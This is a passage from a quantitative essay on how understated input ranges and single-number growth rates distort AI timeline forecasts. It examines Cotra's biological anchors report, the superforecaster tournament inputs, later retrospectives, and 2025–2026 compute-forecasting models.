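| Half | 2.1 OOM | 6.7 OOM | 59% | 1.6 OOM | 48% |

When P follows F, the model includes their shared error, so the output loses the same proportion of its spread as the inputs. Drawing P and F separately is a second mistake, which alone leaves the output with 79% of its proper spread. Halving the spread of the inputs as well cuts that to 39%.

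The effect of understating the input spreads is clearer in the low tail, which determines the chance that advanced AI arrives early, than in the full interval, which still spans 6.7 OOM and may not look overconfident. Before Cotra's adjustment for training runs that companies could already afford, the short class gives about a 16% chance that the requirement is below 10²⁷ FLOP. This chance falls to 8% if every input spread is 30% too small and to 3% if every spread is halved.

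### A total chosen first

Cotra chose the input spreads by working back from a spread for the final requirement, whereas these calculations treat them as separate judgements. After the draft's release, a commenter suggested a much wider range for the size of a transformative model relative to the brain, with a standard deviation of 3 to 5 OOM, and Cotra replied that she found it easier to think about the final spread. She had aimed for roughly ±5 OOM on top of the anchor's own distribution, then divided that uncertainty between model size and scaling behaviour according to which seemed more uncertain. She thought the division fairly arbitrary.

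Cotra didn't say how much probability the ±5 range covers, but it is probably closer to a 68% interval than to a 90% one. Part 3 gives a standard deviation of about 5 orders of magnitude for the two anchors that don't use the formula. The 10% of probability that the short class loses also fits a standard deviation of 4 or 5 better than a 90% interval of ±5. With that interval, the class would lose only about 3%.

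Setting the output's spread first and dividing it among the inputs removes most of the worry about compounding, because adding another factor only makes each input's share smaller. The output's coverage then depends on a single judgement, whether ±5 OOM is wide enough. Narrow-looking inputs are not evidence against that judgement, but the inputs don't support it either. If an analyst instead builds the spread up from evidence on brains, horizons and scaling, it can turn out wider than expected, which can't happen with a spread fixed in advance unless the analyst goes back and changes it.

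The variance shares also become less useful for guiding research, because they partly reflect how Cotra chose to divide a total. Cotra warned in *Draft report on AI timelines*, her post announcing the draft, that many inputs "aren't pinned down well" and that the numbers were still changing.

If the commenter was right about model size, the interval for one horizon class would be much too narrow. With a standard deviation of 3 OOM for size relative to the brain and the rest of the budget unchanged, the output's log spread would be 6.0 OOM, and an interval based on 4.1 OOM would have 74% coverage. With a standard deviation of 5 OOM, coverage would be 53%. One narrow input can reduce coverage here about as much as narrowing every input by 30 to 50%, because F and P together account for most of the variance.

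Cotra did not give the neural network hypotheses very wide ranges because that would count some possibilities twice. Each distribution is conditional on its anchor being the right one, and her other anchors already cover the extremes. A very small brain-like model would need about as little computation as her lifetime anchor implies, and a very large one would need about as much as her evolution anchor implies, or more.

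### The narrower distribution of the genome anchor

The genome anchor uses the same formula but sets P from the information in the human genome, about 7.5 × 10⁸ bytes. The rationale is that evolution searched over compact genomes that encode large brains, and researchers might be able to do something similar. H is log-uniform between about 1 and 32 years, on the assumption that the model needs abilities that evolution selected for over whole generations. The median requirement is about 3 × 10³³ FLOP.

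Cotra notes that this distribution is narrower than those of the neural network hypotheses. She attributes this mainly to using a point estimate for the number of bytes, whereas she used a wide distribution for the brain's FLOP per second. Her second reason is that 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters is close to the size of existing models, so uncertainty about α matters less.

The budget's assumptions give the same ranking. With 3 OOM of uncertainty on either side of the central parameter count, which is Cotra's figure, the log spread of the requirement is about 2.9 OOM, compared with 4.1 OOM for a horizon class. Changes to the parameter count account for 79% of the drop in variance, the shorter reach of α for 15%, and the narrower range of H for 6%.

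The point estimate accounts for little of the narrowing. Biologists know the size of the genome well. Cotra acknowledges that only some fraction of it is likely to matter for the relevant parts of brain development, but a 90% interval of 1 to 100% for that fraction would widen the requirement's log spread by less than 2%. Most of the narrowing occurs because P no longer depends on F, so an error in F affects the requirement once instead of twice.

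It is doubtful whether the genome is a good guide to the number of parameters at all. An architecture of this kind would need more than a million times fewer parameters than an ordinary network performing the same computation, and Cotra is quite sceptical that researchers could design one quickly. If it were easy, she argues, they would already have done it to save money. She accounts for this doubt by giving the genome anchor a low weight, not by widening its distribution, so the distribution looks more precise than those of hypotheses she trusts more.

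### Mixing six anchors

The two remaining anchors do not use the formula. The lifetime anchor multiplies the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second by the billion seconds a person takes to reach peak productivity, at about age 32, to get 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raises the median to 10²⁷ FLOP, partly because the models of 2020 needed far more data than a person does. The evolution anchor multiplies the 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons by 10²⁵ FLOP per second for all the animals alive at a time, to get 10⁴¹ FLOP.

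She then multiplies each of these by a skewed distribution with a standard deviation of about 5 orders of magnitude, which is much wider than the uncertainty in the biological estimates. For example, she cites estimates of 10²⁰ to 10²² for the number of nematodes alive. If that were a 90% interval, doubling its width on the log scale would widen the distribution for the compute requirement by only about 2%.

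The weights are Cotra's probabilities that each anchor is the right description of the minimum requirement:

| Anchor | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ (after removing low values) | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
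| More than any anchor predicts | not estimated | 10% |

These figures come from Part 3 of the report. Secondary accounts differ. Epoch AI's 2022 guide gives the three neural network hypotheses weights of 15%, 30% and 20%, and several of its medians differ from Part 3's by up to one order of magnitude.

The overall forecast is a mixture, with anchors in place of experts and unequal weights. The variance of a mixture has two parts:

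σ² of the mixture = average σ² within the anchors + variance of the anchors' centres

The second part does not depend on the ranges of F, K, α or any other input. With the medians as centres, and leaving out the 10% for "more than any anchor predicts", it is 11.9, a log spread of 3.45 OOM. With Epoch AI's weights and medians, the spread would be 3.1 OOM. A model that entered every input as a single number would still have this much spread. It comes from disagreement about which calculation to do, so multiplying more factors can't produce it.

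Epoch AI's *Direct approach* describes Cotra's model as highly complex, with many free variables that lead to a broad range for the training requirement. The formula for the mixture separates that breadth into the spread within each anchor and the differences between the anchors' medians. If every anchor has the log spread of 4.1 OOM from the budget, the mixture's log spread is 5.4 OOM, and about 41% of its variance comes from the differences between the medians.

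The next table applies the earlier cuts to the mixture. For simplicity, it assumes that all six anchors are normally distributed on the log scale with the same spread, although the genome anchor is narrower and the lifetime and evolution anchors are wider and skewed.

| Spread entered for every input | Coverage for one horizon class | Log spread of the mixture | 90% interval of the mixture spans | Coverage for the mixture |
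|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 5.4 OOM | 17.7 OOM | 90% |
| 30% too small | 75% | 4.5 OOM | 14.9 OOM | 83% |
| Half | 59% | 4.0 OOM | 13.4 OOM | 78% |

Halving the spread of every input reduces the mixture's log spread by only a quarter. The result would still span more than 13 orders of magnitude, and its plot would still be a smooth curve with a single peak, because the anchors' distributions overlap even at half their width. Someone who saw only the final distribution would have little reason to suspect that the input ranges were too narrow.

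To some extent this protection is real. If Cotra's weights are about right, the mixture covers many of the outcomes that a single anchor with narrow inputs would miss. At the top end, she also leaves 10% for requirements beyond every anchor. The 95th percentile of her full distribution therefore has no definite value, and no understatement of the inputs can make it too low. (When she turns the requirement into dates, using forecasts of prices, spending and algorithms, she assumes that such a requirement would rule out transformative AI this century.)

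But the protection depends on the weights, which Cotra considers more debatable than the chance that one of the anchors would work, and more dependent on intuitions that differ from person to person. Readers who change the weights can lose much of the protection without noticing. For example, someone who is sure that short horizons are enough will put all the weight on that class. If the input spreads for that class are half what they should be, that person's 90% interval has 59% coverage instead of 78%, even though they used the same inputs as Cotra.

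## Growth rates entered as single numbers

Cotra gave the compute requirement a very wide distribution, but she entered each growth rate needed to turn it into a date as a single number. With steady growth, the wait in years is t = G / g, where G is the gap and g is the annual growth, both in OOM.

In an invented example, G is 6 OOM with a standard deviation of 1, and g is 0.6 OOM a year with a standard deviation of 0.12. The relative spreads are 1/6 and 0.2, small enough to use as log spreads if both quantities are lognormal. The wait, G/g, then has a median of 10 years and a log spread of √[(1/6)² + 0.2²], or 0.26. This gives a 90% interval of about 6.5 to 15 years and a 0.4% chance that the wait is under 5 years.

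If both spreads should be twice as large, the interval is about 4 to 24 years. The median stays the same, but the chance of a wait under 5 years is 9%, more than twenty times what the analyst thought.

The growth rate contributes 59% of the variance in this example. An analyst who enters it as exactly 0.6 gets an interval of 7.6 to 13.2 years, which contains the true wait 71% of the time if the original spreads were correct. The stated chance of a wait under 5 years falls from 1 in 260 to about 1 in 60,000.

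### One error repeated every year

If a model applies a single logarithmic growth rate g to every year, an error of e in g becomes an error of e × T in log compute after T years. If each year's growth had its own independent error, the typical total error would grow only in proportion to √T.

The table gives the standard deviation of the error in forecast compute when the standard deviation of the error in annual growth is 0.12 OOM, as in the invented case.

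| Years ahead | Independent error each year | Same error every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 OOM (1.3x) | 0.12 OOM (1.3x) |
| 5 | 0.27 OOM (1.9x) | 0.6 OOM (4x) |
| 10 | 0.38 OOM (2.4x) | 1.2 OOM (16x) |
| 25 | 0.6 OOM (4x) | 3 OOM (1,000x) |

From the ninth year on, uncertainty about whether compute has reached the requirement comes more from the growth rate than from the 1 OOM of uncertainty in the gap.

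Real trends are probably somewhere between the two columns, because a rate that is too high for the 2020s may be too low for the 2040s. Epoch AI's projection of the compute in the largest training run allows for uncertainty about the trend. Its interval for 2030 runs from 10^26.7 to 10^29.5 FLOP, which is 2.8 OOM wide. The width nearly doubles to 5.4 OOM by 2040, then grows more slowly, to 7.1 OOM in 2050 and 9.1 in 2080. Errors that partly cancel between decades would slow the widening in this way, and so would a ceiling on spending.

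### Cotra's three trends

Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years. She expected spending on the most expensive training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years after that. She also assumed that algorithmic progress would halve the compute needed to train a transformative model every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. Together, these assumptions imply that effective compute grows by 2.3x to 2.6x a year after 2025, or 0.36 to 0.42 OOM.

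Each trend also has a ceiling, which is itself a point estimate. According to Epoch AI's guide, prices level off after falling by 6 OOM, and spending on training can't exceed 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Cotra limited the gain from algorithms to between 2 and 5 OOM by 2100. The formula t = G / g therefore holds only until a trend starts to level off, and a requirement above the combined ceilings is never met.

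Matthew Barnett made the main objection in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*. He argued that the growth inputs are "just point estimates", so the final distribution, which has a median of about 2052, doesn't include uncertainty about them. He thought including it would make the distribution so much wider that the model would do little to narrow down when advanced AI might arrive.

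He also thought the hardware trend was too fast. Prices had halved only about every 3.5 years in the previous decade, and he gave about a 20% chance that progress would speed up robustly over the next 20 years and stay fast for another 30. He expected the two changes together to widen the distribution and shift it later.

The two changes have opposite effects on the chance of early arrival. As one commenter replied to Barnett, more uncertainty thickens the early tail as well as the late one, so it should raise the probability of transformative AI by 2030. Slower hardware progress lowers that probability. The commenter also suggested that specialised chips and lower-precision arithmetic might make computation for AI cheaper faster than computation in general. That suggestion has held up fairly well so far. Epoch AI's later estimate of about 35% more computation per dollar each year implies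 that the price of computation halves every 2.3 years, close to Cotra's figure.

Barnett is right that the point estimates leave out some uncertainty, but how much this narrows the forecast depends on how uncertain the requirement is. Read as a 95% interval, Epoch AI's range for physical compute in 2050 has a log spread of 1.8 OOM. Under the assumptions of the previous section, the mixture of Cotra's anchors has a log spread of 5.4 OOM. The combined spread is 5.7 OOM, only 5% more than that of the anchors alone, so omitting the uncertainty about physical compute would lower the coverage of a 90% interval only to 88%. If a forecaster instead thought they knew the requirement to within a log spread of 1 OOM, the same omission would lower coverage to 57%. At least for physical compute, the objection is therefore more serious for models with a narrow range for the requirement than for the model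 Barnett was criticising.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, raised a similar objection in 2022, which Scott Alexander quotes in his 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors*. Hobbhahn thought the model was overconfident because it treated core variables as "static singular values rather than distributions that change over time". In his own version, he shortened the halving time for algorithms to between 1.3 and 1.6 years and changed several other inputs, including the weights of the anchors, which brought the median forward to 2036. He still used single numbers for the growth rates and tried to allow for the missing uncertainty afterwards by adjusting his personal forecast, which had a median of 2041.

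Cotra acknowledged much of this, describing the growth forecasts as "much more tentative and unstable" than her distributions for the requirement and encouraging readers to enter their own numbers in a spreadsheet. She wrote that she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress, and she trusted the hardware forecast less for years after about 2040. Her sensitivity analysis gave 2040 as the most aggressive plausible median year and 2080 as the most conservative.

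The sensitivity analysis shows how far the median could move but not how likely such a move is, and it leaves the main distribution unchanged. That distribution gives about an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, calculated as if the growth rates were known exactly.

### The same model with tournament forecasts

Some questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risks closely matched Cotra's inputs. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar put the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's model and left its distribution for the requirement unchanged. Either 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each of the three key questions.

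| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 |
| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Spending on the largest run doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Training compute needed halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

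(The 2.5 years for Cotra's spending is longer than the two years she assumed at first because growth slows as spending approaches its ceiling. Her FLOP per dollar figure comes from a 2022 update.)

Hadshar also ran an aggressive and a conservative case, using the ends of the forecasters' 90% intervals.

| Inputs | Affordable by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 8% | 46% | 78% | about 2050 |
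| Superforecasters, aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
| Superforecasters, conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

Changing only these inputs moves the median by 40 years. Hadshar attributes most of the difference to the trends in price and spending, and more of it to spending. Before any ceilings apply, physical compute grows by 0.24 OOM a year with Cotra's figures and by 0.11 with the superforecasters'. That difference in growth adds up to 3.3 OOM over 25 years, and the superforecasters' forecast also starts about 2 OOM lower. The superforecasters expected faster progress in algorithms, but this probably made little difference because Cotra's ceilings limit the total gain.

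The aggressive case combines the lowest plausible hardware price with the highest plausible spending and algorithmic progress, and the conservative case does the reverse. If the three errors are independent, combining the extremes this way produces a range wider than a 90% interval for the median. That range runs from 2065 to after 2100, so it still doesn't include Cotra's median of 2050.

Hadshar reports that by 2023 Epoch AI's estimate of computation per dollar was outside the superforecasters' 90% interval, and that the most expensive training run had already cost more than their median forecast for 2024. Cotra's hardware figure was also wrong, but closer. The superforecasters made their predictions two years after her report and for an earlier date, so they had more information and less time for errors to build up.

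The tournament's questions did not match Cotra's inputs exactly. They covered the retail price of chips, whereas Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get. They also covered algorithmic progress only up to 2030 and only on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives about a 35% chance that transformative AI will arrive by 2070, but the superforecasters themselves put the chance at 3.75%.

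### Expected and estimated growth

In 2023, Tom Davidson published a successor to Cotra's model that also accounted for how AI systems could contribute to AI research. John Crox updated its inputs in 2025 with Epoch AI's measurements. Alexander used Crox's work to review both models and concluded that Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, while it grew 10.7x. The difference is a factor of about 3 each year, which compounds to about 230 over five years.

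Crox himself puts annual growth at about 2.5x in the original model and 12x in the updated one, so the original is too low by a factor of nearly 5 after one year and about 2,500 after five.

| Growth per year | Alexander | Crox |
|---|---|---|
| Expected, effective compute | 3.6x | 2.5x |
| Later estimate, physical compute | 3.6x | about 4x |
| Later estimate, algorithms | 3.0x | about 3x |
| Later estimate, effective compute | 10.7x | about 12x |
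| Shortfall over five years | 230x | 2,500x |

Alexander gives the figure 3.6x twice, once as the growth that Cotra and Davidson expected in effective compute and once as the later estimate of growth in physical compute alone.

Most of the difference between the two reviews comes from the expected growth rate. Crox's 2.5x describes the default settings of Davidson's interactive model, in which spending increases training compute by about 1.9x a year, software improves by about 1.2x, and hardware improves slowly. Alexander's 3.6x fits Cotra's assumptions for the early 2020s. She expected the cost of the largest training run to rise from $20 million at the end of 2020 to $1 billion in 2025, or 2.2x a year. Cheaper computation (1.3x) and better algorithms (1.2x to 1.4x) raise the total to between 3.5x and 4.1x. After 2025 her assumptions give 2.3x to 2.6x, much like Davidson's. Using a single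 expected rate for both models and all years is therefore a simplification, and 230 is the fairer figure for Cotra's first five years.

The later estimates differ only in physical compute, and that difference is consistent with Epoch AI's own numbers. Its estimates of 2.6x growth in spending and 1.35x growth in computation per dollar multiply to 3.5x, but its direct estimate of growth in training compute is 4.6x.

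In Alexander's figures, algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the shortfall on the log scale. Cotra and Davidson expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, and Epoch AI estimated about 200%. Alexander thinks the forecasts of spending and hardware prices were impressively close. The smaller errors also all made the forecast too late, so they added to the error from algorithms.

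Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on OpenAI's *AI and Efficiency* (2020), which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved every 16 months. She expected progress to be slower towards a transformative model than on a narrow benchmark, which many researchers could work on directly, so she lengthened the halving time to between 2 and 3.5 years. Alexander cites later research in which apparent progress varied by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks and was faster on the hard ones. Cotra had therefore adjusted the figure in the wrong direction. Keeping the halving time at 16 months would have given algorithmic progress of 1.7x a year and removed about 30% of the error in her estimate of it.

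Alexander puts the gap between the AI of 2020 and human-level AI at about 12 orders of magnitude. Closing it takes 21.6 years at 3.6x a year and 11.7 years at 10.7x, so the error in growth moves the date by about ten years. Moving from one of Cotra's horizon classes to the next changes the requirement by 3.5 orders of magnitude, which moves the date by 6.3 years at the slower rate and 3.4 at the faster one. This supports Alexander's view that growth mattered more than the choice of horizon, but he understates the horizon's effect when he says it hardly registers.

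Alexander also says that Epoch AI's numbers bring the date from Davidson's model forward to 2030, which is Crox's average across several scenarios. By Crox's account, those numbers produce only about half of that shift. Updating the growth rates alone moves full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also estimated that 2024 AI systems could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and used this to lower the training requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. That change alone gives 2032, and both together give late 2028. So even in a model with badly wrong growth rates, the training requirement influenced the revised date as much as the growth rates did.

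### A wrong centre and a missing spread

A forecaster who enters growth as a single number can go wrong by choosing the wrong number or by leaving out the range. Cotra's 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030 can be used to estimate the effect of each error. For simplicity, the calculation treats the compute requirement as roughly normal on the log scale with a standard deviation of 5.4 orders of magnitude, so an 8% probability falls 1.4 standard deviations below the mean.

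The first adjustment keeps her expected growth and adds uncertainty around it. If annual growth in OOM is normally distributed around 3.6x, with 10.7x as the 95th percentile, its standard deviation is 0.29 OOM. Over ten years this amounts to 2.9 OOM, which raises the total spread from 5.4 to 6.1 OOM and the chance by 2030 from 8% to 11%.

If we leave out the uncertainty and only correct the growth rate from 3.6x to 10.7x per year throughout the decade, effective compute in 2030 is 4.7 orders of magnitude higher than expected and the chance is about 30%.

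The error in the central growth estimate therefore distorted the 2030 forecast much more than the lack of a range around it. A range wide enough to include the actual growth rate would have changed the forecast only slightly, because the compute requirement was already so uncertain. Faster growth raises the probability of arrival by any date, whereas a wider range lowers it for dates after the median.

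Leaving out the spread in growth rates matters more when the range for the requirement is narrow. In the hypothetical case with a 6 OOM gap, entering growth as a single number understates the probability of a wait of under 5 years by a factor of more than 200.

Judging by the ranges then in use, a careful analyst in the early 2020s would probably not have chosen a range for algorithmic progress that included what happened.

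| Range | Training compute needed halves every | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's values for the anchors | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.2x to 1.4x |
| Studies that Cotra considered | 13 to 36 months | 1.3x to 1.9x |
| Tournament superforecasters' 90% interval | 1.5 to 3.4 years | 1.2x to 1.6x |
| Hobbhahn's best guess, 2022 | 1.3 to 1.6 years | 1.5x to 1.7x |
| Epoch AI's later estimate | 7.6 months | 3x |

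None of the first four ranges includes 3x. Hobbhahn correctly thought Cotra's rate was too slow, but his range was still well below Epoch AI's later estimate. To include a halving time of 7.6 months, an interval centred on 2.5 years on a log scale would also have had to extend to about ten years.

A range for spending growth would have done better than a single number. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* used data up to July 2022 to estimate that training costs had grown by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, with a 90% interval of 0.37 to 0.56, or 2.3x to 3.6x. The later estimate of 2.6x falls within that interval, but this is a weak test because the two estimates cover some of the same years.

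Suppose an analyst had taken the uncertainty about spending from Epoch AI's interval, and had used a halving time of 13 to 42 months for algorithms and a single number for hardware prices. If the errors were independent and the centre was still 3.6x, the 90% interval for total growth would have been about 2.6x to 4.9x a year, well below 10.7x.

An analyst who chose a range for the total directly might have done better. If annual growth in orders of magnitude (OOM) is lognormal with a median equivalent to 3.6x, the narrowest 90% interval that includes 10.7x runs from 2x to 10.7x. That range is wide but not absurd for a forecast about a young industry, and choosing it requires no special insight into algorithms.

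Alexander suggests that a formal sensitivity analysis might have identified the growth rates as crucial if they had been entered as distributions, but that depends on how wide the distributions were. For algorithmic progress, a 90% interval of 13 to 42 months for the halving time has a log spread of 0.06 OOM a year. Over 30 years, ignoring the ceilings, this adds a spread of 1.7 OOM to the output, or about 10% of the variance when the requirement has a spread of 5.4 OOM. The analysis would probably have ranked algorithmic progress as a minor input. If the distribution had been wide enough to include 3x as its 95th percentile, it would have contributed about 60% of the variance. The analyst would therefore have had to suspect that algorithmic progress was very uncertain before the analysis could show that it mattered.

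There was reason to doubt a single growth rate by the end of 2022, when Epoch AI published a new estimate of algorithmic progress in image recognition. It gave a halving time of about 9 months, compared with OpenAI's 16. These correspond to annual gains of 2.5x and 1.7x, although both studies concerned ImageNet. The two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.5 a year, which was larger than the annual gain Cotra had assumed. Neither study had measured progress towards a transformative model.

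### Current estimates of algorithmic progress

Nobody can measure effective compute directly. Researchers can estimate the arithmetic in a training run from the number of chips and how long they ran, but to estimate the contribution of algorithms they have to compare what models from different dates achieve with a given amount of compute. The "observed" growth of 10.7x is therefore the observed growth in physical compute multiplied by a much less certain estimate of algorithmic progress.

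*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates algorithmic progress from the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. In the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families of language models, the logarithm of this length rose roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute, with the same relationship in both. Combined with a theoretical model, this relationship gives algorithmic progress of about 3.5x a year, consistent with the earlier 3x.

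A narrower definition of algorithmic progress can give much lower figures. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a quick review by a self-described non-expert, attributes perhaps a tenfold gain since 2018 to changes in the core learning algorithm, excluding the transformer architecture itself. Over seven or eight years, that is 1.3x to 1.4x a year, close to Cotra's assumption. The review counts several other kinds of improvement separately, so the low figure does not show that her forecast was right.

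The same review notes that nanochat, a recent small language model, matches GPT-2 at one six-hundredth of the training cost. If that took seven years, costs fell by a factor of 2.5 a year. Cheaper hardware must have contributed. If computation per dollar improved by 35% a year, everything else contributed a factor of about 1.9 a year. GPT-2 is an old and easy target, and progress towards a harder one may have been faster.

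Epoch AI's December 2025 estimate of algorithmic progress is about 6x a year, with a range of 1x (no improvement) to 50x. The table applies each rate to the 6 OOM gap in the invented case, assuming physical compute grows by 3.6x a year.

| Gain from algorithms per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Years to close a 6 OOM gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 3.6x | 10.8 |
| 1.3x | 4.7x | 9.0 |
| 3x | 10.8x | 5.8 |
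| 3.5x | 12.6x | 5.5 |
| 6x | 22x | 4.5 |
| 50x | 180x | 2.7 |

The low end of Epoch AI's range has effective compute growing by 3.6x, the same rate that Alexander says Cotra expected. That rate is hard to reconcile with how much less compute it now takes to match older models, but the range is so wide that the size of her error is uncertain by a large factor.

The range affects the date unevenly because growth is in the denominator. Lowering the gain from 3x to 1x adds five years to the wait, while raising it from 3x to 50x removes only about three.

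## Input ranges in compute models of 2025 and 2026

Newer models draw most of their growth rates from distributions, so forecasters have to decide how wide each distribution should be. Often they can base that decision only on a handful of past values or a few published estimates that disagree.

### A model count that depends mostly on one range

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many AI models will exceed given amounts of training compute. Regulators use such thresholds to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ FLOP, and a US framework from January 2025 set one at 10²⁶. Kumar and Manning expect 81 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 45 to 148.

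Their forecast starts from a product of three factors:

largest training run = compute for all AI work × share spent on training × largest model's share of that training

It then fills in the smaller models by assuming that developers will keep dividing compute among model sizes as they did from 2017 to 2023. The inputs are as follows:

- The compute for all AI work grows by about 4.1x a year. This is a weighted average of 3.4x, from another forecast, and 6.3x, the historical growth in training compute. Kumar and Manning add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, which gives a 90% interval of 3.3x to 4.9x. The historical rate is well outside that interval, although it went into the average.
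- The share spent on training released models is 40% in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028. These are point estimates.
- The largest model's share of training compute is lognormal between 5% and 50%.
- Models ten times larger get about ten times as much compute in total. The exponent in this relationship is uniform between 0.9 and 1.1.

Kumar and Manning had seven yearly values as evidence for the largest model's share of compute, but they discarded 2018 as an outlier because a single model used 78% of the compute that year. The remaining six values lay roughly between 10% and 50%. If yearly values were independent draws from an unchanging distribution, the range from the lowest to the highest of six would contain the next value only 71% of the time. It would take 19 values to reach 90%. Kumar and Manning extended the lower end from 10% to 5% because low shares strongly influence the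 result.

A simplified version of the model shows where that influence comes from. If the exponent is 1, each order of magnitude below the largest run contains the same number of models, and

models above a threshold in one year ≈ ln(largest run / threshold) / s

where s is the largest model's share. A share of 50% leaves room for at most two runs of the largest size, while a share of 5% leaves room for twenty. With the central inputs, the formula gives 73 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028, close to the published 81. The table moves one input at a time to the ends of its 90% interval.

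| Input | 90% interval | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Fold range of the count | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model's share | 6.8 to 37% | 120 to 40 | 3.0 | 89% |
| Growth in compute per year | 3.3x to 4.9x | 59 to 85 | 1.4 | 10% |
| Exponent for dividing compute | 0.91 to 1.09 | 79 to 68 | 1.2 | 2% |
| Share spent on training | point estimate | 73 | 1 | 0% |

Together these give the count a fold range of 3.2, compared with 3.3 for the published interval. Almost all of the forecast's uncertainty therefore comes from a range based on six values and a judgement about how far to extend it.

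Extending only one end of that range also shifted the median count. Varying only the largest model's share, between 10% and 50%, would give a count of 38 to 85, with a median of 58. Lowering the minimum share to 5% raised the highest count to 120 and the median to 73, but barely changed the lowest count.

Kumar and Manning also forecast how many models each year will come within one order of magnitude of the largest run. Total compute cancels out of this count, which depends only on how developers divide compute among models. An error in the growth rate therefore would not change the median, which stays at 14 to 16 models a year. The 90% interval for 2028 still runs from 7 to 35 because the count depends on the largest model's share of compute.

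The intervals for growth and for the training share both look too narrow. The two sources for growth differ by nearly a factor of two per year, and the choice of weights matters. Giving the historical rate a weight of 10% instead of 25% lowers the median count from 81 to 64, while a weight of 50% raises it to 101. For the training share, Kumar and Manning cite an Epoch AI model that puts it at 70 to 90%, about twice their figure. With those shares their median rises to 105. (They print identical results for a change in the exponent, but the results fit the training share better, since the count for 2024 doubles.)

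Suppose growth has a 90% interval of 2.7x to 6.3x, and the training share could be off by a factor of 2.3 either way. If the inputs are independent, the interval for the count widens from 45–148 to about 39–169, and the published interval's coverage falls to 81%. The drop is modest because the largest model's share still contributes more than half of the variance.

Kumar and Manning tested the model on data from 2020 to 2023, and all 24 of its 90% intervals contained the actual counts. They consider this strong evidence for the forecast, but they had fitted the model to the same years, many of the counts overlap, and in four cases both the prediction and the count were zero. They warn that their database includes only notable models, so the true counts are probably higher, and that the intervals don't account for this.

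### Pooling estimates that disagree

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether AI could speed up AI research enough that progress keeps accelerating without more chips or researchers. In the model, this happens only if two ratios, the efficiency returns and the capability returns, both exceed 1. The efficiency returns compare how fast AI becomes cheaper to run at a given task with how fast research staff grows. The capability returns measure whether AI is taking over the remaining human tasks fast enough.

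The efficiency returns are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff. Efficiency grows by 0.92 a year on the natural-log scale, or 2.5x, and research staff by 0.86, or 2.4x, so the ratio is 1.07, just above the threshold of 1. In a simulation with six uncertain inputs, both ratios exceed 1 in 49% of draws. Tadepalli cautions that this share is not the probability of an explosion.

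The 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates:

| Evidence | Growth per year (natural log) | Log spread | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of running AI at a fixed score on science questions | 1.17 | 0.45 | 1/2 |
| Compute needed to train language models | 0.99 | 0.29 | 1/6 |
| Compute needed to train image classifiers | 0.92 | 0.47 | 1/6 |
| Gains in training that don't depend on scale | 0.09 | 0.29 (borrowed) | 1/6 |

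Tadepalli enters the pooled rate as a lognormal with a log spread of 0.40, which is the weighted average of the four log spreads. The formula has no term for the differences between the rates, so the log spread would still have been 0.40 if all four studies had found a rate of 0.92.

The mixture formula used earlier for Cotra's anchors adds the missing term, the variance between the sources' centres. That variance is 0.87 and the average variance within the sources is 0.17, which sum to 1.03. The total log spread is therefore about 1.02, two and a half times the simulation's figure.

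Nearly all of the difference comes from the estimate of 0.09. The other three sources have a total log spread of 0.44, so 0.40 would be almost right without it. The low estimate comes from a study that accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. The study attributed 2,700-fold of this to changes whose benefits depend on scale, and the 0.09 covers only the remaining factor of 2.6. It is doubtful whether such a figure describes developers who work at the largest scales. But in the published pool, the estimate lowers the centre without widening the range, which is hard to justify whether or not it belongs there.

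Tadepalli defends averaging the rates themselves rather than their logarithms. In the paper's version of the logarithmic average, each source's precision would also affect its weight. The low estimate has no published precision, so Tadepalli borrowed one from another study. This is a reason to prefer averaging the rates, but it doesn't explain why disagreement between the sources is missing. An ordinary linear pool keeps that disagreement because it averages the sources' whole distributions.

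The next table recalculates the results, approximating the growth in research staff by a lognormal and leaving the capability inputs unchanged.

| Treatment of the four estimates | 95% interval for efficiency returns | Chance that they exceed 1 | Chance that both returns exceed 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
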